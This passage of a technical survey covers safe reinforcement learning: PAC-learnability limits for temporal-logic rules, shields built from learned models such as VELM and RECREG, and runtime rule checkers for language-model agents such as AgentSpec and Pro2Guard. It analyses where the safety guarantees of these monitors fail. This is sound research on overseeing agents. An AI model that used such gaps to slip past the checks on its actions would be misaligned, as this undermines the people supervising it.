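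A translation can also change the agent's training environment, for instance by adding the automaton's memory or by ending runs at random. Alur and colleagues prove that even such a translation cannot guarantee that a policy nearly optimal for the discounted rewards is nearly optimal for the safety rule. If two environments differ by at most 0.001 in every probability, so do their altered versions. Discounted rewards are robust, so if the difference is small enough, the best policy for one altered version is nearly the best for the other. If the translation worked, the best policy for the estimated ledge would therefore be nearly the best on the real ledge, but that policy is to jump, which is far from the best there. The proof assumes that each step in the altered environment takes a limited number of steps in the original one. Whether a translation without this restriction could succeed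 is an open problem.

### Knowledge that makes learning possible

The positive results all add an assumption that either excludes very small leaks or makes them harmless.

According to the other half of Yang and colleagues' theorem, a learner needs no knowledge of the transitions if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps decides whether it holds. Suppose the robot only has to stay out of the pit for 100 steps. If it takes 6,000 steps without falling in, we can be 95% confident that the leak, its chance of falling in at each step, is below 0.0005, and therefore that the risk over 100 steps is below 5%.

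A robot's working life is finite, but the amount of testing needed to show that the robot is safe throughout it grows with its length. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of a violation over a whole working life is at most 5% would take 59 complete working lives without a violation.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) identifies a wider class of learnable objectives. An objective is continuous if a long enough initial part of a run determines its value up to a small error. Discounted rewards have this property because late rewards count for little. The rule $\mathbf{G}\neg\text{pit}$ is not continuous, because a fall into the pit changes its value from 1 to 0 no matter how late it happens.

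A learner that knows the transition graph doesn't need to rule out a leak by counting. In the lever problem, the graph shows which lever can lead to the pit. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives an algorithm for any LTL formula. The algorithm treats a state as known after enough visits and plans a $T$-step policy through the known states. This policy either has nearly the best chance of satisfying the formula or is likely to reach a state that is not yet known. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the automaton, in $T$, and in the required accuracy and confidence.

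Fu and Topcu write that the learner must have identified the transition graph once every state is known. However, counting observed transitions cannot show that an unobserved one is impossible. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) therefore say in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that Fu and Topcu's algorithm requires knowledge of the graph.

The graph alone is not enough to limit the number of samples. Suppose either lever can send the robot to the charger or to the pit, but each lever moves it only once in a million pulls. When the robot moves, one lever sends it to the charger nine times out of ten, and the other only once out of ten. The graph is the same whichever lever is better, and the learner needs about a million pulls to see a single move. This is why Fu and Topcu's bound also depends on the number of steps $T$.

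A lower bound $p_{\min}$ on all nonzero transition probabilities rules out small leaks. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.001, then 3,000 clean steps are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that there is no leak and that the ledge is safe forever. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that relies on such a bound. This is a strong assumption about the physical world, because a designer who sets $p_{\min}$ to 0.001 is claiming that any accident that can happen in a step has at least a one in 1,000 chance of happening.

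### Recurrence time

Perez and colleagues replace $p_{\min}$ with the recurrence time, which measures how quickly a run shows its long-term behaviour. In a finite environment, a run under a fixed policy eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. For a given policy, let $T$ be the smallest number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a set twice with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The recurrence time is the largest $T$ over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

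On the ledge with a leak of 0.001, the run settles only when the robot is in the pit, so for $\epsilon$ = 0.05 the recurrence time is about 3,000 steps. A smaller nonzero leak would make it longer. A designer who knows the recurrence time is at most 3,000 steps therefore knows that the leak is either zero or at least about 0.001.

Their algorithm, called ω-PAC, works as follows:

1. It assumes that every action it has tried fewer than $k$ times in a state leads to certain success, and uses the observed frequencies for the rest.
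2. It computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for $T$ steps from the initial state, and updates its counts.
3. It stops when it has tried every action $k$ times in all the states that the current policy can reach within $T$ steps.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the final policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within $6\epsilon$ of the best possible. The required number of trials is

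$$k = \frac{(|S|\,T)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\alpha}$$

In one test, a robot on a slippery grid had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product model has 12 states and four actions, and the recurrence time is 19. For $\epsilon$ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 71 million trials of each action in each state, which guarantees a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy, and they suggest that far fewer trials may be enough in practice.

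Knowing $p_{\min}$ also gives an upper bound on the recurrence time, but this bound grows exponentially with the number of states. The smallest nonzero probability in the grid is 0.2, which gives a bound of about 22 billion steps, while the actual recurrence time is 19 steps. A designer who knows $p_{\min}$ can therefore obtain a guarantee, but may need an impractical amount of data.

ω-PAC does not make exploration safe, because it treats untried actions as certain successes, even inside the trap. Its estimated value for a policy that heads for the trap can therefore be as high as for one that completes the task.

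RECREG's model-based mode makes the same kind of assumption. Goodall and Belardinelli wrote in 2026 that RECREG offers safety guarantees even when the transition structure is truly unknown. The model-based mode is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it assumes that if an action's lifetime risk exceeds the step limit, its risk within $H$ steps does too. Choosing $H$ therefore means assuming a minimum size for leaks. With a step limit of 0.03, a leak of 0.001 meets the condition only if $H$ is at least 31, and a leak of one in a million only if $H$ is above 30,000.

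### Logic-constrained learning

Methods without a transition model offer a weaker guarantee. One such method, the logic-constrained learning of Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, rewards the agent for progress in the formula's automaton. *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, 2020) adds that in finite environments, the program can calculate during learning the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. If no policy can satisfy the formula, the agent learns what Hasanbeig calls the "best available" policy.

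Some versions conceal an assumption about the transitions in a parameter. Alur and colleagues describe one in which, at every visit to an accepting state of the automaton, the run ends in success with probability $1-\lambda$. The agent then maximises its chance of such an ending. Suppose it has to keep returning to a charger:

- On the first route, the robot has a 0.001 chance of falling into the pit on every round trip, so it is certain to fall eventually.
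- On the second route, it has an 80% chance of getting through at the start, and no risk after that.

With λ = 0.99, a robot on the first route ends in apparent success 91% of the time, so the agent prefers that route, although it has no chance of satisfying the rule. With λ = 0.9999, the rate of apparent success falls to 9%, and the agent chooses correctly. Every environment has a value of λ high enough to work, but how high depends on the transition probabilities. In practice, users simply choose a large value.

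Even with a suitable parameter, the guarantee holds only at convergence and doesn't limit the number of violations before then. Hasanbeig objects to exploration methods that let the agent visit unsafe states, because most physical systems might break before they explored anything useful. His own remedy, safe padding, requires some prior knowledge. Goodall and Belardinelli say that Automata Constrained Q-learning, a recent method that relies on penalties, also makes the policy safe at convergence but gives no explicit guarantee during learning. RECREG's model-free mode has the same limitation.

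### Shields learned from past violations

An agent can also learn the automaton used to compute its shield. An automata learning algorithm starts from recorded runs, each marked as safe or as ending in a violation. It merges histories that have had the same consequences so far, until it has a small automaton that fits all the records.

Suppose nobody has told the robot in the corridor that it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Until the first explosion, all recorded runs are safe. The simplest automaton that fits them has one state and no violations, so the shield blocks nothing. After an explosion on the robot's third step in a row on the bomb, several rules fit the records, such as a limit of two consecutive steps or a limit of two steps in total.

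Further safe runs can rule out a rule that is too strict. If the robot spends two steps on the bomb, leaves, and later returns for one step without an explosion, the limit cannot be two steps in total. But if the algorithm has learned a rule that is too lenient, the agent may discover the error only through another explosion.

A shield like this improves with experience, but it cannot be relied on to prevent the first violation of each kind. If an environment contains twenty dangers with nothing in common, the agent may have to suffer each of them once. The learned automaton also omits any leak that has not yet caused a fall.

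### The case for learning in a simulator

Both logic-constrained learning and learned shields can therefore permit harm early in training. The usual defence is that training takes place in a simulator, which Alur and colleagues describe as the standard assumption in reinforcement learning. The algorithm can call one function that carries out an action and returns the next state, and another that resets the environment to its initial state, so the agent can start again after a simulated fall. If only the final policy will ever control a physical robot, there is little reason to avoid falls during training, and they are often the quickest way to find out where the dangers are.

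A simulator also makes it practical to test for small leaks. Ruling out a leak with a probability of one in a million takes 3 million steps without a leak. A simulator that runs 10,000 steps per second finishes them in five minutes, while a physical robot that makes one attempt per minute would need almost six years.

This defence does not cover an agent that learns on the physical robot. Alur and colleagues' definition allows the "simulator" to be the real system, where resetting after a fall means someone has to lift the robot out of the pit and repair it. Even in a simulation, the agent cannot learn that the ledge can crumble if the programmers did not know this, no matter how many steps it takes.

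## Checking safety inside a learned model

An agent can record the effects of its actions, fit a model to them, and use that model instead of a hand-written simulator to check an action before taking it. The check can prove that no run of the model breaks the rule, but safety in the world also depends on how closely the model matches the world, including in places the agent has never visited.

For example, a car that has only driven on dry roads will learn a braking rate that is too high for wet ones. A proof that uses this rate is correct for the model, but the car can still hit an obstacle in the rain.

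### Fitting equations to experience

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) presents VELM, a method that learns equations of motion and verifies them. VELM uses a symbolic regression program to search for formulas that predict the next state. These formulas are built from the state variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sine and cosine.

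For a cart that balances a pole, the program found that the new position is the old position plus 0.02 times the speed. The formula for the pole's rotation is longer, but one of its terms is $0.3\cos(\theta - 1.58)$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle. This is almost exactly $0.3\sin\theta$, the expected form for gravity's pull on a tilted pole.

Since a fitted formula $f$ is never exact, VELM assumes that the next state can lie anywhere in

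$$f(s,a) + [-\epsilon, \epsilon]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the data so far. The margin $\epsilon$ serves as a disturbance bound, but it comes from the agent's own records instead of the designer.

VELM repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the equations and the margin to all recorded transitions. (To save time, the program skips this step if the old model still covers the new data.)
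2. Train a neural network in the learned model to earn reward.
3. Find a simpler controller that imitates the network and is verifiably safe in the model.
4. Build a shield from this controller, and let the shielded network collect more data in the real environment.

The simpler controller is necessary because reachable sets for neural networks quickly become too large to be useful as approximation errors build up. Its action is a linear function of the state, with different coefficients at each time step. The program Flow* computes sets $S_0, S_1, \ldots, S_H$, which contain every state that the model can reach under this controller at each step of the episode. If a set extends into the unsafe region, VELM makes small random changes to the coefficients to find which direction reduces the overlap. It continues until no set contains an unsafe state and the controller imitates the network as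 well as it can.

At step $t$, the shield allows the network's action if every next state possible under the model lies within one of the sets $S_0$ to $S_{t+1}$. Otherwise, the linear controller acts. The sets cover the whole episode, so the shield can intervene long before a crash. In a cruise control task, it sometimes had to correct the car well before the final steps.

The printed algorithm has a small gap. When the linear controller takes over at step $t$, it continues from the latest set that contains the current state, even if that set belongs to a later step. The controller could then run out of verified steps before the episode ends. The proof requires a set from step $t$ or earlier, so limiting the choice to those sets closes the gap.

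### From the model's error to the agent's risk

The safety theorem assumes that for every state and action, the true next state falls outside the model's range with probability less than $\delta_M$. The agent then stays safe for $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta_M)^t$. If $\delta_M$ is 0.001, this bound is 82% for 200 steps. Raising it to 95% requires a $\delta_M$ of about 0.00026.

The data alone cannot establish such a value. If all errors came independently from the same distribution, the next error would exceed the largest of 10,000 earlier ones with probability 1/10,001, and the chance of this happening at least once in 200 steps would be 2%. But each new policy visits different states, and the program measures the errors on the same records it used to choose the formula. For states the agent has not visited, the theorem relies on the assumption that the true dynamics follow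 a formula of the permitted kind and that the program has found it.

This assumption is reasonable for a swinging pole but less so for a wheel that may hit a kerb, because the permitted formulas cannot express separate rules for before and after the impact.

The first round also has no shield because there is no model yet to build one from. Wang and Zhu's definition of safe exploration explicitly exempts this initial policy.

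The experiments compared VELM with three other methods on ten simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. SAC is an ordinary learning algorithm with no safety mechanism. MBPPO-Lagrangian learns a neural model and limits the expected number of violations. SPICE also learns a neural model, but approximates it with linear equations and looks only about five steps ahead to decide which actions to block.

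VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE overall, and fewer than MBPPO-Lagrangian in every task. Nearly all of its violations came from the unshielded first policy. The paper shows the counts for each task only as curves. It does give the share of actions that the two shields replaced, including these four tasks:

| Task | VELM | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 12% | 81% |
| Swinging a pole close to its limit | 1% | 78% |
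| Cruise control | 23% | 78% |
| Controlling a molecular network | 49% | 79% |

Approximation errors caused SPICE to block safe actions and miss unsafe ones. VELM earned about as much reward as SAC in every task except the molecular network, which starts close to the unsafe region and so needs frequent corrections.

### Simulated futures in a neural world model

VELM needs to observe variables such as position and speed. An agent that plays a video game from the screen gets only pixels, and no short formula predicts the next image. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore combine RECREG with DreamerV3, a learning system that trains a neural network called a world model. The world model compresses the images seen so far into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how this state will change after each action.

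Goodall and Belardinelli add an output that predicts violations of the temporal logic rule. During training, a program updates the rule's automaton after every real step and records whether it has reached a violating state. The network learns to predict this from the latent state, so no product model is needed. The latent state must therefore retain the information about past steps that the automaton would otherwise supply. For example, under the 30-step deadline for surfacing with a diver in *Seaquest*, the network will not predict a missed deadline if its latent state stops encoding the diver after 20 steps.

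Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates 512 futures in the world model. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the backup policy.
2. It calculates the share of futures in which the network predicts a violation.
3. If the share exceeds 0.01, the backup policy acts instead.

The approach builds on an earlier method called approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), which also checks actions by simulating futures in a learned latent model.

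Goodall and Belardinelli tested the diver deadline and the combined rule about divers, oxygen and hits. The simulated futures were 50 steps long for the deadline and 30 for the combined rule. The results are averages over five training runs, with violation rates in units of one in 10,000:

| Method | Combined rule: return | Combined rule: violations | Diver deadline: return | Diver deadline: violations |
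|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no safety mechanism | 2,440 | 5.30 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a penalty for violations | 706 | 9.83 | 580 | 1.86 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.20 | 2,480 | 2.00 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.43 | 2,700 | 2.52 |

RECREG had the highest returns. AMBS had slightly fewer violations under both rules, but the differences were within the margin of error. The shields made little difference to safety under the combined rule, because an agent that plays well already avoids being hit and running out of oxygen. The deadline rule is a better test because the game does not reward meeting the deadline. RECREG reduced the violation rate for that rule by 86%.

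In three navigation tasks where a robot sees only through a forward-facing camera, RECREG reduced violations by about 90% or more compared with DreamerV3 alone. In two of the tasks, the return also fell by more than half.

### How accurate the world model would have to be

None of these results comes with a guarantee. RECREG's theory applies to DreamerV3 only if the world model is accurate enough. As in the model-based mode, the learned and true probabilities of any event after an action must differ by at most the error margin $\epsilon'$ divided by the number of steps the shield looks ahead. With the paper's setting of $\epsilon' = 0.01$, the limit is about 0.00033 for 30 steps and 0.0002 for 50.

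Suppose an enemy submarine appears at the edge of the screen with probability 0.002 per step, but the model's estimate is 0.001. This error alone is three times the limit for 30 steps. The condition is also impractical to check, because it covers every situation that could arise in the game, including those the agent has never seen.

The guarantee would not apply to these experiments even with a perfect world model. The proof subtracts a margin $\epsilon'$ from the step limit, and both are 0.01, so the shield should allow an action only if no simulated future contains a violation. The printed algorithm omits the margin, so it accepts up to 5 violations in 512 futures. An action with a true risk of 0.02, twice the limit, would pass this test about 6% of the time. For the stated margin and a failure probability of 0.01, the proof's formula requires about 106,000 simulated futures per decision.

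The step limits also must not add up to more than the risk limit for the whole episode. A *Seaquest* episode can last 27,000 steps, and 27,000 limits of 0.01 add up to 270. Dividing a risk limit of 0.05 evenly would leave about 0.000002 per step, which is far too small to estimate from 512 futures. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that treating the step limit as a free setting gives up the formal guarantee.

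### When friction or mass changes

A learned model can also become outdated, for instance when a robot picks up a heavy load. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity vary from one episode to the next. The robot cannot observe these quantities directly.

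Their model combines $k$ neural networks $g_1, \ldots, g_k$, trained in advance, and predicts the next state as

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

During an episode, only the weights $b_i$ change. Least squares fits them to the robot's latest movements quickly and without retraining. The policy also receives the weights as input, so it can act differently on ice than on carpet.

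To allow for errors, the shield surrounds each prediction with a region sized by conformal prediction, which sorts past prediction errors by size and uses one of the largest as the limit for the next error. With 99 past errors and a failure probability of 0.02, the limit is the second-largest error. The next error then stays within the limit with probability at least 98%, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors are not exchangeable if the floor has just become icy, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the limit to recent errors.

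If $\Gamma$ is the current limit, the shield requires a predicted distance of more than $2\Gamma$ from any obstacle, because its predictions of the robot and the obstacle can both be wrong. An action predicted to leave the robot 0.5 m from an obstacle is acceptable while $\Gamma$ is 0.1 m, but the shield blocks it if larger errors on the ice raise $\Gamma$ to 0.3 m. When none of the sampled actions is acceptable, the shield chooses the one with the largest remaining margin.

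The theorem limits the average rate of violations to

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the failure probability of the prediction regions, and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for situations in which the shield has no safe action to choose. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0$, this still permits 20 violations per 1,000 steps, and with $\bar\epsilon = 0.05$ it permits 69. The theorem does not limit $\bar\epsilon$ itself. If $\bar\epsilon$ is 1, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Kwon and colleagues write that ensuring $\bar\epsilon = 0$ would take complete knowledge of the dynamics.

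The shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors add up over longer periods. It can therefore let a fast robot reach a position where no action can avoid a collision. A second mechanism partly compensates by training the policy to avoid regions with high long-term cost.

In simulated tasks with two types of robot, the combined method had lower violation rates than most of six other algorithms and kept competitive returns, even when friction, mass and the other hidden quantities were outside their training range. The other algorithms received the true values of these quantities, while the shielded agent had to infer them. The violation rates appear only in plots.

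But Kwon and colleagues first trained the $k$ networks on a million simulated steps from an ordinary reinforcement learning policy without a shield.

### Software for building shields

Designers who can write down a model can now use software for much of the remaining work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present TempestPy, a Python library that connects their shield synthesis program Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. Previously, users had to convert Tempest's output themselves.

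The user still has to supply:

- a model of the environment in the PRISM language, with all transition probabilities that matter for safety. For other agents, the user can specify possible moves instead, and the program assumes the worst.
- a safety property, such as the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.
- a risk threshold, such as 0.05.
- a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model.

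The library writes the model automatically only for MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving agents. The environment and the model come from the same definition, which is possible only because the environment is itself a program, so no translation function is necessary. Whatever is verified in the model is therefore true in the environment.

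In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 rarely fell in and soon earned high rewards, while an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. The threshold applies to each action separately, so, as with the puddles, it does not limit the risk of a whole run. In the other test, the threshold was zero and an adversary patrolled the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary reliably.

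TempestPy stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use a more compact representation and to add automatic translation for a robot simulator and a library of multi-agent environments.

### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands on a computer or directing a household robot. No PRISM model describes everything that such an agent may encounter. *AgentSpec* (2025) uses no transition model. Each of its rules consists of a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response, for example "before the agent deletes a file outside its folder, ask the user". In tests with agents that write and run code, such rules prevented unsafe executions in more than 90% of cases. They can stop a recognisably dangerous action, but they cannot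 detect that a harmless-looking action will make a later violation unavoidable.

*Pro2Guard* (2025) predicts unsafe states with a model learned from logs. The model's states are combinations of facts, such as "there is metal in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each transition probability is the fraction of times one combination followed another in earlier runs. The program uses these probabilities to compute the chance of reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold. If the agent switched on the microwave in 40 of the 50 logged cases in which there was metal inside, the estimated risk is at least 0.8 as soon as the metal goes in.

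The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without a choice of actions. It describes what happens when the agent behaves as it did in the logs, so it does not show which alternative action would be safer. The frequencies also depend on the language model and its instructions, so the old logs may no longer predict what the agent will do after either is updated.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

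*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of argument to advanced AI systems. It calls for a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, in the model, the system meets the specification. These correspond to the three ingredients of a shield.

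The obvious difficulty is the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbolic models, not to the physical world. For the most concerning threats, such as engineered diseases, it argues that the relevant biology and human behaviour are too complex to model and that the initial conditions are impossible to measure in enough detail.

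Proponents reply that the model does not have to be complete. It can leave outcomes open where knowledge is lacking, or assign probabilities to competing hypotheses, and the guarantee can limit the risk of failure instead of ruling it out. AI systems could help write such models, and human experts could then examine them. An expert can read VELM's equations, for instance, but not DreamerV3's latent state.

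The water tank example supports this reply. The shield works even though its abstraction leaves out why people use hot water, because the physical limits on the flow cover everything they might do. The same approach could work for other systems with known components and limits. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a programme along these lines, called Safeguarded AI, intended for applications such as energy networks.

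A language-model agent with internet access is a harder case because it can message people and start programs, whose reactions have no comparable limits. A conservative model would have to treat serious harm as a possible result of almost any message, so a shield that permits no violations would block nearly everything the agent does. To make the shield useful, someone would need evidence that most of those reactions cannot happen.
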